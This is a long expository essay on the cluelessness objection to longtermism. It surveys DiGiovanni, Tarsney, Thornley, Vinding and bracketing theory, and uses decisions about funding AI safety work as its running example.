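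Lewis grants that geopolitical questions are easier than questions about the far future, but thinks they differ only in degree. In both cases, forecasters rely on chains of uncertain inferences and may have missed something important. Forecasters have beaten chance on geopolitical questions, which Lewis takes as a reason to expect "better than nothing" guesses about the far future.

DiGiovanni answers that superforecasters, who have the best records on such questions, succeed where the surprises resemble things we already know. Elections and referendums involve people and institutions that we understand fairly well. The long-run effect of an AI safety programme may depend on how superintelligent systems develop or what a civilisation does after it spreads into space, and nobody has observed either. DiGiovanni grants that forecasting research is weak evidence that our intuitions about such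 things are reliable. But we have to weigh it against evidence that those intuitions are biased, and it is unclear how to do so, because any intuition about the right weights would itself have to be weighed against evidence of bias.

Research on longer forecasts doesn't settle the matter. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Christian Tarsney (2022) notes that the accuracy of experts in Philip Tetlock's study of political judgement declined towards chance about five years out, but stayed significantly above it. He knows of no body of forecasts that look more than a century ahead. Lewis's argument therefore extrapolates from questions that resolve within a year or so to ones that may take millennia.

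Richard Chappell, a philosopher who defends consequentialism, objects to the demand for a non-arbitrary method of arriving at a credence. In *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026), he argues that the evidence may support an exact credence even if we have no reliable procedure for finding it. He also distinguishes being unsure what to conclude about a hard question from holding that nobody could reasonably reach a conclusion, which he thinks is a very strong claim to make in advance. For example, we can reasonably expect starting a nuclear war to make the world worse overall.

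One commenter asked Chappell to imagine an "Anti-Richard" who disagrees with him about nuclear war because the survivors might become more careful, or aliens with better values might replace us. The commenter asked why anyone should trust one of the two over the other. Chappell replied that no neutral procedure settles philosophical disputes either, and that anyone who insists on one will end up doubting almost everything. The commenter answered that we do sometimes have a reason to trust one side. If Anti-Richard thought it safe to jump off a cliff, we should believe Chappell instead, because evolution has weeded out people who think such jumps are safe. No such selection has acted on beliefs about the total effects of nuclear war until the end of time. Chappell and the commenter disagree about whether we need independent evidence that a judgement is reliable before we may act on it.

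### Whether unknown effects cancel

Another reply is that effects we know nothing about are as likely to be good as bad, so we can ignore them and compare the effects we do know about. DiGiovanni attributes versions of this reply to MacAskill and to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MacAskill's version concerns how our actions change who is born over the coming millennia. Few people in this debate would object to that version, since Greaves's account of simple cluelessness says much the same. The dispute is over whether the reasoning also covers systematic effects that we haven't discovered.

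DiGiovanni argues that discoveries undermine the assumption that the catch-all adds equally to the value of acting and of not acting. Suppose the campaigners for digital minds had made this assumption about their campaign. Once they learn that the campaign could help misaligned AIs, they have reasons to revise the assumption in both directions, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if those reasons were exactly equally strong.

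This argument doesn't show that we should never assume symmetry. If you consider every possible bias of a coin equally likely, your credence in heads should be 1/2 before the first toss and 2/3 after one toss that lands heads. The toss breaks the symmetry without showing that 1/2 was wrong beforehand. But altruists are no longer in the position of someone before the first toss, which helps DiGiovanni's case. They have already discovered many considerations for and against their projects, so they can't justify symmetry by saying they have no information.

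Robi Rahman objected in a comment on DiGiovanni's post that if discoveries show which way our estimates are biased, we should correct the estimates and act on them. DiGiovanni replied that the discoveries suggest corrections in several directions, and that being unable to combine these corrections is different from learning that none is needed.

Nearly 34,000 people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute in favour of pausing advanced AI development. DiGiovanni imagines someone who defers to the signatories a little but can't tell whether a pause would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. If the reasons on each side balanced exactly, 6,000 more signatures should tip this person in favour of the pause. DiGiovanni thinks that so small an addition should leave them as clueless as before. An entrant in the forum's 2026 competition disagreed and said that the extra signatures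 would shift their own credence slightly, and that any wavering would show only that they hadn't finished thinking. Neither side has much of an argument to persuade someone who doesn't share its intuition about the case.

Chappell instead proposes treating an action's visible short-run value as a positive predictor of its long-run value, a principle called Value Correlation. On this view, saving a life or giving people more control over their own lives will more likely help than hurt in the long run. If this is right, the short-term benefits of making AI systems safer are evidence that the work's long-run effects are good too. The commenter who invented Anti-Richard answered that a correlation of unknown strength is just one more consideration to add to the conflicting ones. To settle the sign, the correlation would have to be strong enough to outweigh specific worries such as complacent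 AI companies, and Chappell doesn't estimate its strength.

### Near-term lock-in and Tarsney's model

We might not need to forecast the distant future in detail if we can influence a near-term event with lasting effects. Greaves and MacAskill call a state of the world persistent if the world, once in it, can be expected to stay there for an extremely long time. Human extinction is the clearest example. Control of civilisation by a superintelligent AI might be another, since it could copy itself and suppress opposition indefinitely. If the world may soon settle into one of several persistent states, and we can make a better one more likely, the benefit won't fade. They add that a lock-in of AI values differs from extinction because there will probably be a huge population whichever values are locked in. Improving those lives is good even if, as some philosophers believe, the future will contain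 more bad than good.

Tarsney, whose paper appeared in the journal *Synthese* in 2023 as *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, modelled how much persistence this strategy needs. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on pandemic risks slightly raises the probability that an intelligent civilisation exists in a thousand years' time. The benefit of the research lasts until an event comes along that would have left the world in the same condition with or without it. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the research had saved, for instance, or another intelligent species might evolve and replace an extinct humanity. If such events occur at an average rate of r per year, the probability that none has happened by time t is e^(−rt). The expected value of the research is

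EV = p × ∫ V(t) · e^(−rt) dt,

where p is the change in the probability of survival and V(t) is how much better it is, per year, for the civilisation to exist at time t. The integral runs from a thousand years from now until the universe, or in a second version the Solar System, can no longer support life.

Tarsney estimates p by supposing that if all of humanity worked only on survival for a thousand years, it could raise the probability of surviving that period by at least one percentage point. One million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. V(t) grows roughly with the cube of time if people settle other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, and remains constant if they stay in the Solar System. The table gives the value of the research as a multiple of the value of the health programmes.

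| Nullifying events per year (r) | People settle other stars | People stay in the Solar System |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻³ | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 4.4 trillion | 1.2 |

The research has the higher expected value if r is below about 0.000135 per year with space settlement, or about 0.000000012 without it. Tarsney thinks it plausible but not obvious that r is below the first threshold, and he considers the second extremely demanding. But he deliberately chose a low value for p. If p were 10⁻¹⁰ and the Solar System supported a hundred times as much value as today, the second threshold would rise to 0.006.

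Uncertainty about r also strengthens the longtermist case. Even a 1% credence that r is 10⁻⁶ and that people will settle the stars contributes 470,000 times the value of the health programmes. Tarsney therefore concludes that the longtermist case looks robust for people who simply maximise expected value, but that it may depend on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

The model addresses the worry that our influence will fade, which is different from DiGiovanni's. Tarsney assumes precise probabilities and takes the target state to be better than the alternative. He also sets aside harmful side effects, because he thinks most longtermists and their critics disagree about something else. Since p multiplies everything else in the model, reversing its sign turns a gain 33,000 times that of the health programmes into an equally large loss, and the sign matters more when the outcome is more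 persistent.

DiGiovanni regards lock-in as one of the strongest approaches in theory, but finds the same two gaps as in the four-future model. We picture the possible lock-ins too coarsely to rank them, and we can't tell whether our efforts make the intended one more likely. It doesn't help much that the event is near, because nobody has experience of shaping the values of a superintelligent system. An intervention can also affect lock-ins other than its target. For example, helping the United States win a race to build advanced AI might favour liberal democratic values while making a takeover by misaligned AI more likely. Greaves and MacAskill's point about population removes one source of doubt about the value of these futures, but it doesn't show which is better.

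### Better-informed successors

If we know too little to act well now, perhaps we should help people who will know more. Greaves and MacAskill suggest paying for research into which interventions work, or saving money in a fund that pays out when a good enough opportunity appears. Risky investments returned about 7% a year between 1870 and 2015, whereas even a 90% chance that governments would misuse the fund within a century is equivalent to a risk of only about 2% a year. They conclude that anyone who thinks the far future is intractable has to show that there is nothing useful to do now and almost certainly never will be.

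DiGiovanni divides such strategies by how much they disturb the rest of the world. Building a movement or seeking influence over AI companies disturbs it a lot, and raises the problems of lock-in again. Saving money or doing research privately disturbs it less, and DiGiovanni agrees that it could lead our successors to better interventions. But other donors might copy the saver and fail to fund something urgent, or a researcher might become absorbed in a question and later attempt something worse than they otherwise would have.

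DiGiovanni acknowledges that these side effects sound like nitpicks. For someone with precise credences, gathering information never lowers the expected value of a decision if it has no other effects, because they can ignore what they learn. But saving and research take resources from other uses and change what other people do. These effects matter only if the small harms could have consequences as large as the benefits, which an impartial altruist who cares about the whole future can't easily rule out. Elias Schmied, commenting on DiGiovanni's post, named this as the biggest point of disagreement. After thinking about it, Schmied still doubted that the proposed dangers of promoting wisdom, cooperation and altruism could outweigh the apparent benefits.

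This approach also has some historical support. The writer Brian Tomasik imagines an effective altruist in 1800 who could not have foreseen computers or nuclear weapons but might have guessed correctly that peace and philosophical reflection were worth promoting. DiGiovanni thinks this is weak evidence about the far future, because human welfare over the past two centuries has depended mainly on economic and social forces, and the forces that matter most after superintelligence arrives may be quite different.

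### Everyday choices and where the line falls

Everyone is unaware of some possible consequences of everything they do. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that if this doesn't make us clueless about ordinary decisions, it is unclear why it should make us clueless about the impartial good. DiGiovanni replies that we can trust our intuitions about a decision if we understand the mechanisms that determine its results and have a record of consistent success in similar cases. Eating a sandwich for lunch meets both conditions, because we know roughly what food does to a body and people regularly eat sandwiches safely. According to DiGiovanni, choosing an AI safety programme for its effect on all future welfare meets neither, because we poorly understand what drives those effects and altruists keep finding considerations that reverse their conclusions.

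The competition entrant who would have updated on the signatures argued that these tests don't separate the two cases, because understanding the known mechanisms of digestion can't limit dangers we don't understand, and nobody has eaten this particular sandwich before. The first point is fair. But a long record of people eating sandwiches can limit dangers that nobody has identified, because if sandwiches often killed people in some unknown way, we would have noticed the deaths. The second test is therefore more important, and attempts to improve the far future can't yet pass it, since nobody has seen how any of them turns out.

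Jim Buhler asks where, between choosing lunch and trying to influence the far future, we should stop trusting our best guess. His short story *The Train to Arbitraryland*, which he entered in the competition, is set on a train whose passengers want to get off just before their judgements become arbitrary. At the first station, they consider whether to press a button certain to make humanity vanish. At the next, they consider whether to stop a superintelligent AI trying to kill everyone. Later stations involve persuading the US government to take nuclear risks more seriously and, last, building a community of people who work on AI safety.

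Each station adds ways for the action to backfire. Stopping an attack might leave humanity less prepared for the next one, much as putting out small forest fires can make later fires worse. This risk hardly matters if the attacker is a superintelligence that would almost certainly succeed, but it matters more if many people would probably survive the attack. One passenger gets off before the first station, unsure whether human extinction would be bad. Another, Tony, stays on for a while but gets off before the train reaches any choice a real person might face. Tony admits that the exact location of the border is unclear to him.

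Buhler accepts that DiGiovanni never meant to deny that we can judge the idealised cases. The story challenges the claim that the line comes before every real choice, and Buhler thinks looking for a counterexample is the most promising way to test the argument. One reader doubted that the early stations help with this, because the buttons there are labelled with their long-run consequences, which we don't know in real decisions. Asked whether humans are always clueless from an impartial point of view, DiGiovanni said that we are probably clueless at present about how any two actions compare, but that much more evidence and better models of the cosmos might change this for some of them.

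## Choosing when the sign stays indeterminate

A donor who cannot tell whether AI safety work makes the future better still has to decide what to do with the money. The maximality rule permits either funding the work or doing nothing. Critics object that leaving options unranked is irrational, because people who do so can end up with results that they themselves consider worse.

### Whether unranked options are irrational

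Elga argues this with two bets on some claim H, offered one straight after the other. The first loses $10 if H is true and pays $15 if it is false. The second pays $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both gains $5 whatever happens. If q is the probability of H, the expected values are

first bet: 15(1 − q) − 10q = 15 − 25q

second bet: 15q − 10(1 − q) = 25q − 10.

Suppose your credence in H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. The first bet is then worth between −$5 and $12.50, and the second between −$7.50 and $10. Taking either bet is incomparable with refusing it, so maximality permits you to refuse each in turn and end up with nothing, although taking both would have guaranteed you $5. With a precise credence q, you would refuse the first bet only if q were at least 0.6 and the second only if q were at most 0.4, so you would never refuse both.

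Money pumps illustrate a similar point with trades. In the first table of examples above, Y was incomparable with both X and X plus a bonus of 0.5. Someone who holds X with the bonus may swap it for Y and then swap Y for plain X. Each swap is permissible, but after both, they have lost the bonus and gained nothing.

In *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025), DiGiovanni answers that people with imprecise credences don't have to make these swaps, since they don't prefer what they would get. They can also consider the whole sequence when choosing each step, which the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz calls wise choice. More controversially, DiGiovanni is sympathetic to the view that rationality concerns only a person's attitudes at a single time, so a bad pattern of choices over time doesn't show that the person is irrational.

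Wise choice also deals with Elga's bets. Refusing both is worse than taking both, so a person who has refused the first can see that they should take the second. The drawback is that a past refusal affects what is permissible, even though it doesn't change what the second bet pays. If nobody had offered the first bet, refusing the second would have been permissible.

Caspar Hare's *Take the Sugar* (2010) raised a different puzzle about preferences that a small bonus cannot settle. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two sealed envelopes contains X and which contains Y, and someone then adds a bonus of 0.5 to the left one. On every function the left envelope is worth 0.5 more in expectation, so maximality requires you to take it. But you know that if you looked inside, you would be choosing either between X plus the bonus and Y, or between Y plus the bonus and X, and would have no preference.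 If you should defer to your better-informed self, you may take either envelope. Hare favours taking the bonus.

Christian Tarsney, Harvey Lederman and Dean Spears (2025) use a related conflict to argue against incomparability. They show that if some outcomes are incomparable, two principles conflict. The first is that one gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. The second is that a gamble is better if it improves some people's prospects and leaves everyone else's equally good. DiGiovanni could partly reply with his general position that awkward results from a decision rule are no reason to adopt more precise beliefs than the evidence supports. This defends imprecise credences, but someone who has them still has to give up one of the principles.

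Another complaint is that maximality permits far too much. DiGiovanni replies that it still gives sensible guidance for ordinary goals, such as not getting hit by a car. If it offers no guidance only when the goal is the welfare of everyone who will ever live, he thinks the problem is how ambitious that goal is.

### The liberal and worst-case rules

Mogensen also considered other rules for imprecise credences. Under the liberal rule, an option is permissible if it has the highest expected value on at least one credence function. With only two options, this rule agrees with maximality, so it cannot help a donor choosing between AI safety work and doing nothing. With three or more options, it is stricter than maximality because it excludes a compromise that does fairly well on every function but is not best on any.

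The worst-case rule, also called gamma-maximin, is to choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. It settles the choice between X, worth between −1 and 3, and doing nothing, worth 0, in favor of doing nothing. But it would give the same answer if X's upper figure were three million. It also does worse than maximality on Elga's bets when someone considers them one at a time, because it requires refusing each of them.

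For AI safety, the rule's verdict would depend on what the donor measures. If the donor measures value relative to doing nothing, so that doing nothing counts as zero, then doing nothing beats any programme with an indeterminate sign. If the donor measures the total value of the future, doing nothing also has a terrible worst case, and the donor has to compare two very uncertain worst cases to see which is less bad.

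### Thornley's coin flip

Some newer proposals come from the Effective Altruism Forum's 2026 essay competition, which drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, who has written with DiGiovanni on cluelessness. They gave the first prize of $2,500 to Elliott Thornley, and $1,500 each to Magnus Vinding and to an author using the name Impartial Partially. They saw some promise in the winning essays, but their minds had "not been significantly changed", and they did not award an additional prize of up to $50,000. All three had already defended versions of the problem, so their reasons are more informative than their verdict.

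Thornley (2026), in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, looks at what happens when people have more than two options. Suppose the representor contains two probability functions, on which three options have these expected values:

| Option | First function | Second function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| Coin flip between A and B | 5 | 5 |

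Neither A nor B beats C on both functions, so maximality permits C if only those three options are available. Thornley thinks choosing C is still wrong, because it is not the best option on either function. Anyone with a fair coin also has a fourth option, flipping it to choose between A and B, which beats C on both functions. By DiGiovanni's standard, this should justify an impartial preference for the coin flip over C. That contradicts his conclusion that no such preference is ever justified.

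The result holds generally when there are finitely many options and the representor includes its boundary and every mixture of its functions. In that case, if an option is not best on any function, some lottery over the other options beats it on every function. An option that is uniquely best on some function never loses in this way. Thornley therefore recommends choosing such an option, for example by using the probabilities you would give if you had to name numbers. This recommendation is close to the liberal rule, but Thornley derives it from assumptions that a defender of maximality would find hard to reject.

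Thornley used a $5 donation to Make-A-Wish to show that the argument applies to real choices. Reflection on our present evidence could hardly show that $5 is better than both $4.99 and $5.01, so this donation is presumably not best on any function. A commenter replied that the three amounts might be equally good, in which case $5 could still be joint best. Thornley conceded that comparing an option with neighbouring amounts doesn't rule it out. The remaining test is whether reflection could show that the option is the best available, or joint best, which is much harder to determine.

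Clifton thinks an option gets very weak support from being best on a single function. Continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one function and terrible on another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause. He would not let such support override other plausible moral views. Thornley's rule permits both options, and also doing nothing if that is uniquely best on some function. It therefore rules out some options but does not settle whether to do AI safety work at all.

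Clifton also doubts that anyone has to prefer the coin flip. Once the coin has landed, the person holds either A or B and no longer has a preference between that and C. The principle of Tarsney, Lederman and Spears forbids this pattern. One way to avoid the pattern is to add functions to the representor on which the coin is correlated with the unknown facts, so that the flip no longer guarantees 5. Thornley answers that it is hard to see what could justify such functions when the coin plainly has nothing to do with those facts.

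### Vinding's graded score

In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Vinding (2026) objects that maximality is all-or-nothing. Suppose a group of beings faces lifelong torture, and an action could do anything from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Maximality permits doing nothing, because the action might add that nanosecond. A tiny piece of evidence that ruled out the added nanosecond would make the action obligatory, even though much stronger evidence in its favour had made no difference.

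Vinding proposes that one option can be better than another to a degree. If A beats B on every function, A is fully favoured, with a score of 1. Otherwise the score is

(midpoint of A − midpoint of B) ÷ (half-width of A + half-width of B),

where the midpoint and half-width are those of each option's range of expected values. If A ranges from −1 to 100 and B from −100 to 1, the midpoints are 49.5 and −49.5 and both half-widths are 50.5, so A scores 99 ÷ 101, or about 0.98. Against doing nothing, X scores 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. A bonus of 0.5 raises this to 0.75, and a bonus of 1 raises it to 1. Small improvements therefore always count for something.

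Vinding stresses that the formula is only one illustration of a graded approach. Its recommendations can be very weak when the stakes are astronomical. If an intervention has a certain benefit d and its other effects range evenly from −h to h, its score is d/h. A $100 donation to bednets that saves 0.025 lives, but whose other long-run effects might range from ten billion lives lost to ten billion saved, would score 0.0000000000025.

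Mogensen thought the essay's concerns about maximality were worth taking seriously, but was unsure how to understand the alternative. Whether to prefer A to B looks like a yes-or-no question, so it is unclear what a preference of degree 0.5 would be. Clifton mainly worries that the edges of our representors are too vague for us to say that one option is better than another even to some degree.

Clifton also points out that the score can reverse when we add the same background to both options. Vinding gives an example with four functions:

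| Option | Expected values on four functions | Midpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, −1, −1, −1 | 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −1 |
| A with background Z | 0, −2, 0, 0 | −1 |
| B with background Z | −1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 |

Z adds −1, −1, 1 and 1 to both options, so the difference between them on each function stays the same, but the score for A over B changes from 0.5 to −0.5. Vinding replies that we may have to compare ranges of total value instead of differences, and that maximality has stranger results. Comparing ranges of total value is awkward for an altruist, however, because no donation affects most of the universe's value, yet the advice would depend on how uncertain we are about that background value.

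DiGiovanni objects to the score's inputs. He sees no reason to think that the upper end of an intervention's range is further from zero than the lower end, and without such a reason the score has no clear sign. Vinding thinks the arguments for research into better estimates, and for building up money and skilled people, are stronger than those against. He also mentions efforts to make future AI systems robustly cooperative as a plausible candidate. DiGiovanni answers that side effects on lock-in could dominate here too. Under the graded approach, a single function that ranks the options differently can't block a verdict, as it can under maximality, but the approach still needs evidence about whether the long-run effects are good or bad on balance.

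### Bracketing

The proposals so far try to reach an answer by considering all the consequences together. Bracketing instead means setting aside the effects about which one is clueless and choosing based on the rest. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a formal theory.

In the choice between bednets and Make-A-Wish, suppose the nets are better by 10 for a child who would otherwise die of malaria, worse by 1 for the child who would have had the wish, and anywhere from 75 worse to 15 better for future people. The total ranges from −66 to 24, so the options are incomparable. If we set aside the future people, the nets are better by 9.

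Kollin and colleagues describe two ways to decide what to set aside. Bottom-up bracketing considers each beneficiary separately, drops everyone for whom we can't say which option is better, and adds up the rest. Top-down bracketing looks for the largest groups whose combined welfare we can compare, and follows their verdict if those groups agree. Both favour the nets here, but they come apart in the following case, where the probability of some event E could be anything from 0 to 1:

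| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, if E happens | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| A, if E does not happen | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| B, if E happens | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| B, if E does not happen | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

We can't say which option is better for person 2 or for person 3, so bottom-up bracketing drops both and recommends A for the sake of person 1. Yet B produces more welfare whether or not E happens. Top-down bracketing recommends B because we can compare the totals for all three people, which is why Kollin and colleagues prefer it. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) defends the bottom-up version, arguing that altruistic reasons come from individual people and that only person 1 has a definite complaint. The essay moved DiGiovanni somewhat towards bottom-up bracketing.

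Mogensen's comment on the essay shows that what bottom-up bracketing recommends can depend on how we divide up the beneficiaries. We can call whoever would get 20 under B "Twiggy". Twiggy is person 3 if E happens and person 2 if it doesn't, and is certain to be worse off under A. If we count Twiggy and the remaining person as the beneficiaries instead of persons 2 and 3, B is better for Twiggy by 20, while A is better for the remaining person by 10 and for person 1 by 1. Bottom-up bracketing now recommends B by 9, although only the labels have changed.

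Real choices raise the same difficulty, since most actions affect who will exist. Kollin and colleagues suggest using regions of space and time as the units instead of people. In *Bracketing cluelessness* (2025), Clifton admits that neither choice is very good, because it is hard to see why such a region should matter morally, and dividing by persons may leave us with little guidance. DiGiovanni notes that a donation to bednets seems good for some far-future people and bad for others, and that we cannot tell whether the good outweighs the bad.

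Top-down bracketing can also produce conflicting groups. Persuading people to eat fewer animal products helps farmed animals but may increase the number of wild animals with bad lives. If we can compare the options for each group but not for both together, the campaign is better for farmed animals and worse for wild ones, and the theory doesn't tell us whether to run it. Both versions of bracketing can also rank three options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Kollin and colleagues reply that their theory is about which option to choose, not which is better, and they extend it to sequences of choices in a way that avoids money pumps.

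They conclude that bracketing favours work with near-term benefits over longtermist work, including efforts to reduce AI risk, because attempts to steer towards a good lock-in may backfire. Reducing nuclear arsenals, for instance, might weaken deterrence.

One commenter on Clifton's post objected that AI might soon kill many of the people who receive bednets. A donor could then set aside the far future and still fund AI safety for the sake of people now alive. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, a 0.1% risk of catastrophe this century and a 1% cut in that risk for $1 billion, give a rough idea of the size of this benefit. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people alive today, the spending saves

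8 × 10⁹ × 0.001 × 0.01 = 80,000 lives,

or 0.008 lives per $100. This is about a third of their figure for bednets. With a 1% risk, the low end of what surveyed experts tended to say, it would be 0.08 lives, about three times as many as bednets save.

A reply in the same discussion argued that we may not know whether any particular project reduces the risk, even over the next few decades, because the result depends on unfamiliar dynamics we have little evidence about. It also suggested, less confidently, that if only near-term welfare counts, the best work on animal welfare may do more good for the money. Setting aside the far future removes the need to ask whether humans would govern it better than AIs, but complacent companies or a faster race could also harm people alive today.

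### Other moral norms

DiGiovanni thinks we still have reasons to act when impartial altruism gives no verdict. Honesty requires us not to deceive a colleague, and compassion gives us reason to help someone in pain, whether or not anyone can add up all the consequences. If impartial altruism permits several actions, he argues, we should choose among them by reasons like these instead of relying on an arbitrary estimate. He thinks that many moral views include a duty to address ongoing atrocities, and that this duty supports work against factory farming. He would also give more weight to constraints on how we may treat others, since we can no longer expect a huge benefit from breaking them.

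This approach needs some way of combining moral views. If we add up each view's evaluation of an option, weighted by how plausible we find the view, the enormous and indeterminate stakes of impartial altruism make the total indeterminate too. DiGiovanni thinks a form of approval voting could avoid this. An option gets a vote from each view that permits it, so a view that permits every option has no effect on the result. However, the grouping problem may return here. According to the title of an entry listed in the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), bracketing among moral views "Needs a Rule for How We Slice Up Views".

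DiGiovanni doubts that these other norms would restore the longtermist case for particular projects. A duty to prevent future atrocities gives us no reason to act if, as far as we can tell, acting could just as well make them worse. But he is sympathetic to maximising expected value for the people one personally cares about, within moral constraints, because he does not think this limits the relevant consequences arbitrarily. An AI researcher could then work on safety to protect family and friends, if there are grounds to expect the work to make them safer.
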